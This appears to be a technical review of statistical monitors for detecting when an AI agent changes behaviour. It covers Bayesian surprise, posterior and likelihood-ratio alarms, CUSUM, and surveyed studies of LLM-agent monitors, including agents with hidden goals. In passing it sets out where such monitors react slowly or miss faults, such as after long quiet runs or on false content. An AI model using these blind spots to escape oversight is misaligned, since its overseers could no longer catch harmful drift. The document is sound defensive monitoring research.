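Excess movement over many runs suggests that something in the monitoring set-up is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. The agents may have changed partway, the candidate models may be poor, or the observer may be updating badly. Observers who overreact to evidence or neglect the prior show too much movement, and those who underreact show too little. The language models that Imran and colleagues tested made updates that were too small, so they would be expected to show too little movement. Augenblick, Lazarus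 and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A human reviewer who follows a long run of nearly uninformative steps sees mostly weak evidence.

Random error in the stated beliefs also inflates movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to language-model agents, puts the inflation per step at twice the variance of the error. If a language model's reported probability of "not A" has random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, a thousand steps add 0.8 to the movement, about nine times the budget of 0.09. An observer who computes the posterior by formula doesn't have this problem.

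### The missing sign

KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the observer became more or less suspicious. An ordinary step right after an early outside read lowers suspicion and scores 0.073 bits. The fourth read in a row after 50 quiet steps raises suspicion but scores only 0.067 bits. An alarm with a threshold low enough to catch that fourth read would also go off at the ordinary step.

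The log of the Bayes factor does have a sign. The Bayes factor is the number by which an observation multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. The statistician I. J. Good describes its logarithm, in *Weight of Evidence*, as a weight placed in one pan or the other of the scales of justice. The weights add up in a simple way:

old log odds + weight of evidence = new log odds

An outside read at the start gives 3.81 bits of evidence for the hypothesis "not A". An ordinary step gives 0.44 bits against it, or 0.64 bits if the step comes right after the read.

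The easiest fix is to make the KL divergence negative whenever the probability of Model A rises, so that the alarm responds only when suspicion grows. With more than two models, someone has to decide which shifts count as worse. For example, a shift from Model C to Model B is an improvement even if Model A's probability stays the same.

### False alarms and detection delay

A low false alarm rate can mean either a small probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm or a long average run length, which is the average number of observations before the first false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define the false alarm rate as one divided by the average run length, so a monitor with an average run length of 1,000 observations has a rate of 0.001 per observation. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes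 the average run length as the "lifespan" of a monitor until someone has to reset it.

The detection delay is the number of observations between the change point and the alarm. It can depend on when the change happens and on what the agent did before, so theorists usually work with the worst case. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but makes false alarms more frequent, so two monitors can be compared fairly only at the same false alarm rate.

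Repeated checks can greatly inflate the false alarm rate. *Who Drifted* (2026) demonstrates this in systems where one language model grades another's output and the goal is to detect changes in the grader. A common monitor, which tests a recent window against a baseline at the 5% level after each observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

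### Alarms on the posterior

The observer can raise an alarm when the probability of "not A" reaches a threshold such as 0.95, rather than when the beliefs have moved a certain distance. If the starting prior and the models are right, no more than 5% of these alarms concern an agent that follows Model A, because the observer still gives Model A a probability of at most 5% when the alarm is raised. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a test that Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s. Shiryaev's test raises an alarm when the posterior probability that a change has already happened reaches b, and its probability of a false alarm is at most 1 − b.

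The guarantee depends on a prior for when changes happen. Shiryaev's test is exactly optimal if the change has the same known probability at every step. As *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) points out, without a prior on the change point the probability of a false alarm isn't well defined, so theorists use the average run length instead.

Alarms on the posterior are easy to explain to the person who answers them, and they reflect the direction of the belief change. But if the monitor doesn't discount old observations, a long run of ordinary steps delays the alarm. After 50 ordinary steps, the probability of "not A" reaches 0.95 only at the seventh read in a row. After 500, it reaches that level only at the 47th.

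### Likelihood ratios and Ville's inequality

A different guarantee requires no prior. The observer picks an alternative, such as Model C, and after every step computes how much better it has predicted the whole record than Model A has:

L = P(all observations | C) / P(all observations | A)

An outside read multiplies L by 30, and an ordinary step multiplies it by 0.408. If the agent follows Model A, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 0.408 = 1, so L does not grow on average. Alan Turing noticed this property of Bayes factors in 1940 or 1941, as his wartime assistant recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979). Turing used the logarithms of these factors to break German ciphers, and was one of several people who independently invented sequential analysis, a set of statistical methods for making decisions as data arrive.

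The same fact can be used to set an alarm. L behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one coin and stakes everything on each step at fair odds. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k coins. So a monitor that alerts when L reaches 20 (4.3 bits) has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every step forever. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain that the inequality is only slightly loose in practice, and that the looseness comes mainly from wealth jumping past the threshold instead of landing on it. The jumps are large for the software agent, where a single read takes L from 1 to 30, so the true chance of a false alarm is about 2.4%.

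The 4.3-bit threshold is far easier to reach than the entropy budget's 10.8 bits, and its guarantee holds for Model A itself rather than for an average over the prior. This is possible because Ville's inequality takes into account the direction of every piece of evidence, while the budget uses only the average size of the belief changes.

The observer can split the stake between Models B and C in proportion to their priors. L then becomes the Bayes factor for "not A", and the 5% guarantee still holds. This test is equivalent to an alarm on the posterior. With a starting prior of 0.90 on Model A, L reaches 20 exactly when the probability of "not A" reaches 0.69. The stricter alarm at 0.95 corresponds to L = 171, so an agent that follows Model A has at most a 0.6% chance of ever setting it off. That bound holds even if the starting prior was wrong, provided Model A's likelihoods are right.

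Those likelihoods can also be given as ranges. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) covers models that give only limits for each probability, and requires every bet to be fair or unfavourable throughout the range. Suppose the engineer knows only that a normal agent makes outside reads on at most 3% of its steps. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 20 after a read and by 0.412 after an ordinary step breaks even on average at a rate of 3% and loses at any lower rate. The guarantee then covers all such agents, but evidence against an agent that follows Model C builds up more slowly, at 2.1 bits a step instead of 2.4.

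Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of these models, any monitor with a lifetime guarantee can be matched by a betting monitor that raises its alarm no later. They also give an example of a monitor that records too little. An agent moves left or right along a line, and the model predicts that 75% of its moves succeed. In the real world, wind makes 95% of moves to the right succeed but only 55% of moves to the left. If the agent moves both ways equally often, the overall rate is still 75%, so a monitor that doesn't record direction can't detect the mismatch. In tests on 925 monitoring problems, a monitor that could use features like direction missed far fewer mismatches.

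The likelihood ratio also responds slowly after a long quiet run, because the gambler has lost nearly everything betting on a change that hadn't happened yet. Fifty ordinary steps lower log₂ L for Model C to −64.6 bits, and it then takes 15 reads in a row to raise it to 4.3.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. E. S. Page introduced it for quality control in factories in the 1950s. After each observation x, the monitor computes:

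W = max(0, previous W + log₂ (P(x | C) / P(x | A)))

W measures the evidence that a change to Model C happened at some past moment, using the moment for which that evidence is strongest. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. An outside read adds 4.91 bits to W and an ordinary step subtracts 1.29, so a reasonably long run of ordinary steps brings W back to zero, and the monitor can then detect a change as quickly as it could at the start.

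Like constant forgetting, this gives up the lifetime guarantee. The average run length is still guaranteed to be at least 2 to the power b steps when W is in bits, so a threshold of 10 bits ensures an average of at least 1,024 steps. For the software agent, the actual average is about 13,000 steps, since only a cluster of at least three slips can reach 10 bits. If the agent starts to follow Model C, the alarm comes after about five steps on average.

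CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same average run length, if the observer knows the behaviour before and after the change and the steps are independent. Halme and Koivunen also give a limit that no method can beat when false alarms are very rare:

shortest possible delay ≈ log₂ (average run length) / KL(new behaviour || old behaviour)

This KL divergence between next-step predictions is 2.43 bits for a change from Model A to Model C and 0.43 bits for a change from Model A to Model B. With an average run length of 1,000 steps, the formula gives about 4 steps for Model C and 23 for Model B.

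CUSUM is optimal for the worst case, a change at the very start. Halme and Koivunen simulated a small shift in the mean of noisy measurements and set all methods to an average run length of 1,000. CUSUM had the smallest maximum delay, but Shiryaev's test was faster for many later change points.

CUSUM's performance depends heavily on the named alternative. If the software agent turns careless instead of hostile, the CUSUM for Model C loses 0.05 bits per step on average, and only a chance cluster of reads can trigger it. The observer can run a second CUSUM for Model B and average the two. Shin and colleagues show that averaging such detectors preserves the guarantee if the average is taken over likelihood ratios rather than their logarithms. With two detectors, the alarm needs at most one extra bit of evidence.

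Their method also works without a full model of normal behaviour. They applied it to the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, assuming only that no game ends with a margin above 80 points and that the team's average margin before the change was −1 or worse. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

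### The alarms on one example

The next table shows how many consecutive outside reads trigger each alarm after a quiet run, and how often each alarm goes off for an agent that never leaves Model A. The observer uses forgetting only in the second row.

| Alarm | Reads needed after 50 quiet steps | Reads needed after 500 quiet steps | False alarms under Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise per step, 0.5 bits | 6 | 45 | at least 10% of agents |
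| Surprise per step, 0.5 bits, forgetting at c = 0.01 | 2 | 2 | roughly every 800 steps |
| Running sum, 10.8 bits | never | never | at most 6% of agents |
| Probability of "not A", 0.95 | 7 | 47 | at most 0.6% of agents |
| Likelihood ratio for C, 4.3 bits | 15 | 133 | at most 5% of agents |
| Likelihood ratio for B and C mixed, 4.3 bits | 6 | 46 | at most 5% of agents |
| CUSUM for C, 7 bits | 2 | 2 | roughly every 900 steps |
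| CUSUM for C, 10 bits | 3 | 3 | roughly every 13,000 steps |

Without forgetting, an alarm on surprise per step is too sensitive at the start and almost insensitive later. A single slip in the first five steps triggers it, which happens with about one normal agent in ten. With forgetting, it performs about as well as a CUSUM with a threshold of 7 bits. The CUSUM has a signed score and a guaranteed average run length, though only of 128 steps at that threshold. The surprise alarm responds to a change towards any model on the list, so the engineer doesn't have to pick one.

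For a monitor that must run for months, a CUSUM or an alarm on the posterior with forgetting is the better trigger. Bayesian surprise is more useful for showing a reviewer which steps changed the observer's beliefs. A likelihood ratio with Ville's guarantee suits short runs that start afresh, such as a single task, because their quiet stretches are short.

Calibrated thresholds allow faster alarms than guaranteed thresholds, which are more cautious, but they give up some certainty. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes both kinds for a test that tracks a checking program's scores for a language model's unfinished answer. The threshold from Ville's inequality strictly limits false alarms. A threshold fitted to past answers can be much lower, but its limit holds only with high probability because the sample may be unrepresentative. In *Who Drifted*, a calibrated relative of CUSUM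 kept false alarms within the limit but missed a subtle change in the grader, which a betting test that needed no calibration data caught.

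## What tests on drivers, software and AI agents have found

The alarms in the last comparison were tested on an invented agent with known likelihoods. Researchers have also calculated surprise from recordings of traffic, simulated computer networks, robots' cameras and the logs of AI agents. Their results are hard to compare because researchers use "surprise" to mean different things. Some measured a change in beliefs about explanations, while others measured a change in a forecast or a prediction error.

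### Road traffic

In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström of Waymo calculated four kinds of surprise at the behaviour of human drivers. Waymo's self-driving cars record the vehicles around them. A neural network trained on real traffic predicts where another vehicle will be at each moment over the next few seconds. It gives a probability to every route the driver might take and puts a bell curve around each point on a route, with wider curves for points further into the future. The forecast for one moment is a mixture of these curves.

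The routes resemble candidate models, but the researchers measured changes in the predicted position, not in the probabilities of the routes. Their prior is the forecast the network made h seconds ago, and their posterior is its current forecast for the same moment, z seconds ahead. They call the KL divergence between these two forecasts Bayesian surprise, but it is closer to postdictive surprise, as was the measure called Bayesian surprise in *Mutual Information Surprise*.

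The researchers added two measures of their own because the standard ones gave inconvenient readings. Surprisal is above zero even when the most probable thing happens. To calculate it for a position, the observer also has to divide the road into cells, and the result depends on their size. Halving the length of small cells adds about one bit to every reading. The replacement is:

Residual Information = log (probability of the most probable outcome / probability of the actual outcome)

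This is zero for the most probable outcome, and the size of the cells cancels out. For the software agent, an ordinary first step scores zero instead of 0.07 bits, and an outside read scores 4.37 bits instead of 4.44. However, a log has no natural division into equal cells, as a road does. If the observer records which of 1,000 equally probable file names each ordinary step used, each name has a probability of about 0.001. The outside read is then the most probable single outcome and scores zero, while each ordinary step scores 5.6 bits.

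KL divergence has a different problem. It is hardly ever zero in traffic, because the forecast for a given moment gets more precise as that moment approaches. Suppose the standard deviation of a car's predicted position shrinks from 2 metres to 0.5 metres around the same centre. The car has done nothing unexpected, but the KL divergence is 1.32 bits, more than for the first outside read. KL divergence is also positive when an observation rules out one of several expected possibilities. If a car drives along a motorway with its turn signal on, the driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten the signal, and neither should surprise anyone.

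The second new measure, Antithesis, therefore adds up the contributions to the KL divergence only from outcomes that became more probable and whose surprisal under the prior was above the prior's entropy, which is the average surprisal. In the software agent example, Models B and C meet both conditions after the first outside read, so the score is 0.737 + 0.967 = 1.70 bits, compared with zero after an ordinary first step.

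An ordinary step right after a read lowers suspicion, and it also scores zero instead of 0.073 bits. So Antithesis partly supplies the sign that KL divergence lacks. But it reacts to any unexpected explanation that gains probability, including a harmless one. For example, an observer who was sure of Model C would get a high score on learning that the agent was doing its task.

The researchers tried all four measures on two events from Waymo's recordings. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of the vehicle on its left, and in the other, a car braked and stopped in the middle of a right turn with another car behind it. Surprisal stayed above zero even outside the events, most visibly in the braking case, and Antithesis was zero more often than KL divergence was. Measures of belief change can also react earlier than surprisal, because hard braking changes a car's predicted position before it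 has much effect on the actual one. Comparing the current forecast with an older one made the peaks of Antithesis higher and earlier. Changing how far ahead the forecasts extended had no consistent effect.

This shows that the calculation works on real traffic, but not how well it would work as an alarm, because the researchers chose both events for being surprising and didn't report how often the measures would react during uneventful driving. They also point out that many surprising actions don't matter, such as an unexpected stop on a parallel road, so a practical system would need a filter for relevance. They suggest counting a traffic conflict only when a car behaves surprisingly while close to another, since cars often pass close to each other in everyday overtaking.

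### Software that adapts itself

Bencomo and Belaggoun (2014), in *A world full of surprises*, proposed Bayesian surprise for software that reconfigures itself as conditions change. The software acts as its own observer by keeping probabilities about the state of the world. A large divergence between these probabilities before and after an event signals that the software should either adapt or flag an abnormal situation.

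An engineer has to know how large a divergence is worth acting on. In *Modelling Uncertainty for Requirements* (2023), Walton, Samin and Bencomo tried to find out by checking how often surprises of different sizes coincide with failures in a simulated network that keeps backup copies of data on several servers. The network has to keep costs low, write data quickly and keep enough links active. At every step, the controlling program holds a probability that each requirement will fail. The researchers counted a failure whenever the network stopped meeting a requirement it had met at the step before.

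Their "Bayesian surprise" is the log of the ratio of the probability of failure after the step to the probability before it, the quantity that Itti and Baldi measure in wows. They didn't average it over a set of beliefs, so it isn't a KL divergence, and it can be negative. They then mapped the scores to the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, and sorted them into ten equal bins. With the usual sigmoid, 0.5 means no change, and a score between 0.6 and 0.7 means the probability of failure grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8.

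The researchers reported averages over five runs of 500 steps. Cost failures occurred at 73% of the steps that scored between 0.6 and 0.7, but at 34% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. For writing speed, the rates were 62% between 0.6 and 0.7 and 42% between 0.8 and 0.9. So a moderate rise in the estimated probability of failure was a worse sign than a larger one. For the number of active links, the relationship was reversed. Failures were most common between 0.3 and 0.5, where the estimated probability of failure had just fallen, with rates of 51% and 41% in the two bins. Walton and colleagues take this as evidence of a fault in the controlling program. This is a sensible use of the method, because the observer's beliefs may be wrong if surprise and failure don't go together.

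An alarm on the 0.6 to 0.7 bin, the source of the 73% figure, would have missed at least half of the cost failures. Only 35 steps fell into that bin. About half of all cost failures had scores between 0.4 and 0.5, but so did about half of all steps, so the scores didn't set these failures apart. Combining requirements made the signal more reliable but rarer. The cost failure rate was 94% when the scores for cost and writing speed were both between 0.6 and 0.7, which happened at 24 steps.

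In *Surprise! Surprise! Learn and Adapt*, Samin, Walton and Bencomo (2025) used the same simulator to test surprise as a way to control learning. The program has to learn how two network layouts affect the three requirements. After each action, it moves its beliefs back towards their starting values by an amount that depends on the surprise, calculated with the same formula for γ that Liakoni and colleagues used. Samin and colleagues wrote the algorithm for Bayesian surprise but ran the experiments with confidence-corrected surprise and Bayes factor surprise, so the results aren't evidence about KL(posterior || prior).

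In the first four of seven scenarios, the program chose layouts much as it did with probabilities set by experts, and it met the requirements about as often. In the last three, which simulated frequent equipment failures and the loss of a whole site, it deviated from the intended choices. Its choices improved when the researchers made the first 50 actions random. Bayes factor surprise gave worse results, and the researchers dropped it.

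The assumed change probability was chosen by trial and error, and only values between about 0.58 and 0.67 produced the intended behaviour. These values are far above the 0.01 used in the running example. An observer who used forgetting with a change probability of 0.6 would go most of the way back to the starting prior at every step and could accumulate hardly any evidence.

### Robot memory

A robot that works for hours can't store everything its camera captures. *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) used surprise to choose what to keep. An encoder called V-JEPA-2 turns the latest 64 video frames into 1,024 numbers that describe the scene. The program fits a bell curve to the last 64 values of each number. It then scores a new frame by the average distance, in standard deviations, between the new values and the centres of their curves. The robot stores a clip of eight frames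 whenever the score peaks well above its typical level.

The researchers tested adding the clips to an existing robot memory, which keeps a map of the scene and how it changes. GPT-5-mini used the memory to answer questions about seven recordings. The researchers also tried clips taken at regular intervals or at random moments, with the same storage limit.

| Memory | Share of questions answered correctly | Error in position, in metres | Error in time, in minutes |
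|---|---|---|---|
| No clips | 0.711 | 41.75 | 1.79 |
| Clips at regular intervals | 0.761 | 40.34 | 1.94 |
| Clips at random moments | 0.761 | 41.26 | 1.97 |
| Clips at surprising moments | 0.796 | 36.57 | 1.51 |

Surprise-based storage kept 1.7% of the frames. Accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher with clips chosen by surprise than with the other clips, which also improved the answers. The benefit of choosing by surprise was clearer for questions about when something happened, where the other clips made the answers worse.

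Gorlo and colleagues also used the score to find where one event in a video ends and another begins. On a collection of general videos, it achieved an average F1 score of 0.833, compared with 0.748 for the best earlier method that didn't look ahead. F1 accounts for both missed and false boundaries. On Olympic sports videos, it scored 0.423, compared with 0.547 for the best such method. Finding the boundaries in those videos, such as the end of the run-up in a triple jump, depends on knowing the sport.

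The paper argues that, for a predictor this simple, Bayesian surprise and surprisal are nearly equivalent. For a single number, let μ and σ be the centre and standard deviation of the bell curve, W the length of the window, and z the new value. The argument then goes as follows, with divergences in nats:

1. The new value is one of W in the window, so it moves the centre by about (z − μ) / W. This ignores the effect of the old value that drops out.
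2. If only the centre moves, the KL divergence between the new curve and the old one is the squared movement divided by 2σ², which is (z − μ)² / (2σ²W²).
3. The surprisal of z is (z − μ)² / (2σ²) plus a term that doesn't depend on z.
4. The KL divergence is therefore about (surprisal − that term) / W².

The second step is weak because a new value also changes the width of the curve. The paper treats this effect as a remainder, but the remainder is of the same order as the main term for ordinary frames and can be much larger for unusual ones. If the new value is three standard deviations from the centre and W is 64, the full KL divergence is about 0.0046 nats, four times the 0.0011 that the simplified formula gives.

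This wouldn't matter much with just one number, since both measures would still rise with distance from the centre. But KL divergence gives extra weight to a large jump in a few numbers, so with 1,024 of them the two measures can rank frames differently. They are still closely related here, as they were when Anikin fitted bell curves to sounds.

The robot experiment is therefore good evidence that unusual moments are worth storing, but it can't show that belief change identifies them better than surprisal does. The program uses a single bell curve, with no competing explanations, so it can't recognise an event that is improbable but uninformative. Gorlo and colleagues note that richer predictors can separate the two measures, and that Bayesian surprise matched human judgments of event boundaries better than surprisal did in earlier work. Their program also has a short memory, so a surprising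 object triggers storage each time it reappears.

### Beliefs elicited from language models

A language model can act as an observer if researchers ask what it believes before and after it sees the evidence. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses this idea to search datasets for surprising findings. GPT-4o proposes a hypothesis, such as a link between two variables, then writes and runs an analysis to test it. The system rewards findings that change GPT-4o's beliefs.

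The researchers measure GPT-4o's belief by asking it several times whether the hypothesis is true. If k of n answers are "true", they represent the belief by a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. This is a curve over the possible probabilities that the hypothesis is true, and it gets narrower as n grows. They ask again after GPT-4o has seen the results and add the new answers to the old ones to get the posterior. The surprise is KL(posterior || prior).

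Suppose they ask ten times before the results and ten times afterwards. If eight answers are "true" before and only one afterwards, the average belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45 and the surprise is 3.5 bits. If eight are "true" both times, the surprise is still 0.12 bits even though the answers haven't changed, because twenty answers give a narrower distribution than ten. Antithesis was meant to solve this problem in traffic. AutoDiscovery handles it more crudely, by counting a finding as surprising only if the average belief crosses 0.5.

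The researchers then had people with advanced degrees in science or engineering judge the findings, assigning three people to each hypothesis. They compared Bayesian surprise with rewards based on asking GPT-4o directly whether a finding was surprising, interesting or useful. The table shows how often the human judges agreed that a finding was surprising.

| What the search rewarded | Findings that also surprised people |
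|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% |
| GPT-4o calls the finding surprising | 11% |
| GPT-4o calls the finding interesting | 15% |
| GPT-4o calls the finding useful | 21% |

This is the strongest result in favour of measuring belief change with a language model. Comparing the model's beliefs before and after the evidence gave a far better signal than asking the same model whether it was surprised. However, the judges saw only findings that the searches had produced, so the experiment doesn't show how many surprising findings the system missed. The advantage was also limited to surprise, as people found the results of all four searches about equally interesting and useful.

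The search method mattered less. With a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset, AutoDiscovery's tree search found 5% to 29% more surprising hypotheses than other search methods using the same reward, and it did best on 17 of 21 datasets.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, later found a flaw in AutoDiscovery. It gets each prior from the language model without showing the model its earlier findings, so a result that follows from those findings can still register as a surprise. The equivalent in the monitoring loop would be never using the posterior as the next prior. If the software agent made three outside reads in a row at the start, each would then score 1.23 bits, whereas carrying the beliefs forward would give 1.23, 0.72 and 0.17 bits.

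To measure the effect, the researchers used GPT-5-mini on five datasets, with 200 hypotheses per run. They replaced KL divergence with the change in average belief and counted a change of at least 0.3 as a surprise. With the original priors, a run produced 85.1 surprises on average. First showing the language model the 25 most similar earlier findings lowered this number by 31.8, or about 37%, while showing it all the earlier findings lowered it by only 28.2. The extra information also created new surprises, equal to 16% of the original number.

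The researchers also asked experts whether the missing surprises were spurious, since the drop alone doesn't prove it. The experts judged that earlier findings would have been informative about 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). These shares are lower than 37% but still large. A monitor that queries a language model for its beliefs at every step should therefore include the relevant history in the question, because otherwise old evidence can trigger another alert.

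*SPIKE-RL* (2025) applies the idea to video. A language model that can process video writes several hypotheses in plain words and gives each a probability before and after a new frame. The prior accounts for the earlier frames, and the score is KL(posterior || prior) over the hypotheses. This is very close to the monitoring loop, and a person who sees a high score can read which hypotheses gained or lost probability. The main difference is that the language model provides the posterior directly, whereas the monitoring loop calculates it from likelihoods.

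### Monitors of language-model agents

Monitors for AI agents mostly rely on prediction errors or on training examples of failure. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built one that needs only records of healthy runs. The monitor converts each step into numbers that describe what the agent wrote, how uncertain it was about its words, and how it used its tools. An echo-state network, whose connections are mostly random and fixed, learns to predict the next step's numbers.

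The monitor then turns prediction errors into an alarm:

1. It divides each error by the typical size of that error in healthy runs, squares it, and takes the largest result as the surprise at the step. It averages this over several networks.
2. It accumulates the surprise with a CUSUM, so errors slightly above normal add up if they persist.
3. It keeps separate totals for the text, the uncertainty and the tool use, and raises an alarm when the largest total crosses a threshold. Dubey set the threshold so that about 5% of healthy runs in a validation set would cross it.

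Accumulation matters because an agent that drifts slowly away from its task may be quite predictable from one step to the next. The monitor detected 40 percentage points more failures than a simpler detector that judged every step separately when the failing run lasted at least nine steps after the fault began, but only 9 points more when it lasted three or fewer.

Dubey tested several monitors on 2,823 agent runs, many with faults he had introduced deliberately. The agents used Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all old models by late 2026. The main monitor worked better on some types of fault and some datasets than on others.

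| Fault | Share detected, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors build on each other | 17% to 100% |
| Agent drifts from its goal | 66% to 86% on four of five datasets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5% to 50% |
| Agent receives the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor was good at detecting changes in what an agent did but poor at detecting false content. After calibration on a Qwen agent, it was no better than chance on a Llama agent with the same tasks and tools, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. When Dubey recalibrated it on the Llama agent, it ranked a failing run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time. The failure to transfer between agents is an example of the problem with likelihoods fitted on test runs.

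Simple checks did better than the monitor where the task allowed them. One check recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the data its tools had returned. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the detection rate to 96%. With so few healthy runs, the first check's actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. Both checks also require someone to know in advance what a correct run must contain.

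Dubey also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge a sample of the runs. It detected 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. It detected every case of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context, compared with 100% for the monitor. The two methods therefore complement each other.

A monitor can learn directly from records of failed runs, if they are available. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a neural network to estimate, after each step, the probability that a run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. Training needs only a final verdict for each run, not a label for each step. On four benchmarks for web browsing, customer service and computer work, the network ranked moments by risk more accurately than every earlier method they tried, for every number of further steps tested. With a threshold intended to give false alarms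 on 10% of successful runs, it warned of between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

PrefixGuard's risk estimate is a belief about how the run will end, and each step updates it. The alarm depends on the current estimate, not on how much it changed, so it resembles an alarm on the posterior. An observer could also calculate the KL divergence between successive estimates, which would be 0.80 bits if the risk rose from 0.05 to 0.4 in one step. But the estimate covers only success and failure, so even a large change wouldn't show whether the agent was careless or had another goal.

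Huang and colleagues also converted the network's histories into a small diagram of states and checked it against five rules for a customer service task. Of 265 runs that the benchmark had marked as successful, 21 broke a rule.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to read an agent's record, decide whether something has gone wrong and identify the first bad step. The agent can then return to the point before the error instead of starting again. To create training examples, they inserted errors into good runs and had another language model continue from there. This produced a set of 63,484 runs, half of them faulty, with errors such as bad reasoning, pointless loops and carrying on after the task was finished. The trained detector beat general-purpose language models, but it learned from artificial errors, and a real agent with a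 hidden goal may behave quite differently.

None of these monitors keeps a list of candidate models and scores the change in their probabilities. A limited search found no published monitor of language-model agents that does this. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026, including nine anomaly detectors. Some of the detectors look for measurable signals, such as repeated actions or departures from earlier runs, while most of the others have a language model judge the record against the task or safety requirements. The review doesn't describe any of them as updating beliefs over rival explanations of the agent's behavior. Such a monitor may exist outside these studies, but the method is evidently not standard.

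The CENTRY system of Banerjee and Raju, which chooses its responses based on updated estimates of risk, comes closest to using Bayesian surprise, the KL divergence between prior and posterior. In theory, its own "surprise" is the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of the system's behaviour, but the true distribution is unknown, so at runtime CENTRY uses surprisal instead. It already computes probabilities for the sources of risk before and after each observation, so adding Bayesian surprise would take one more calculation.
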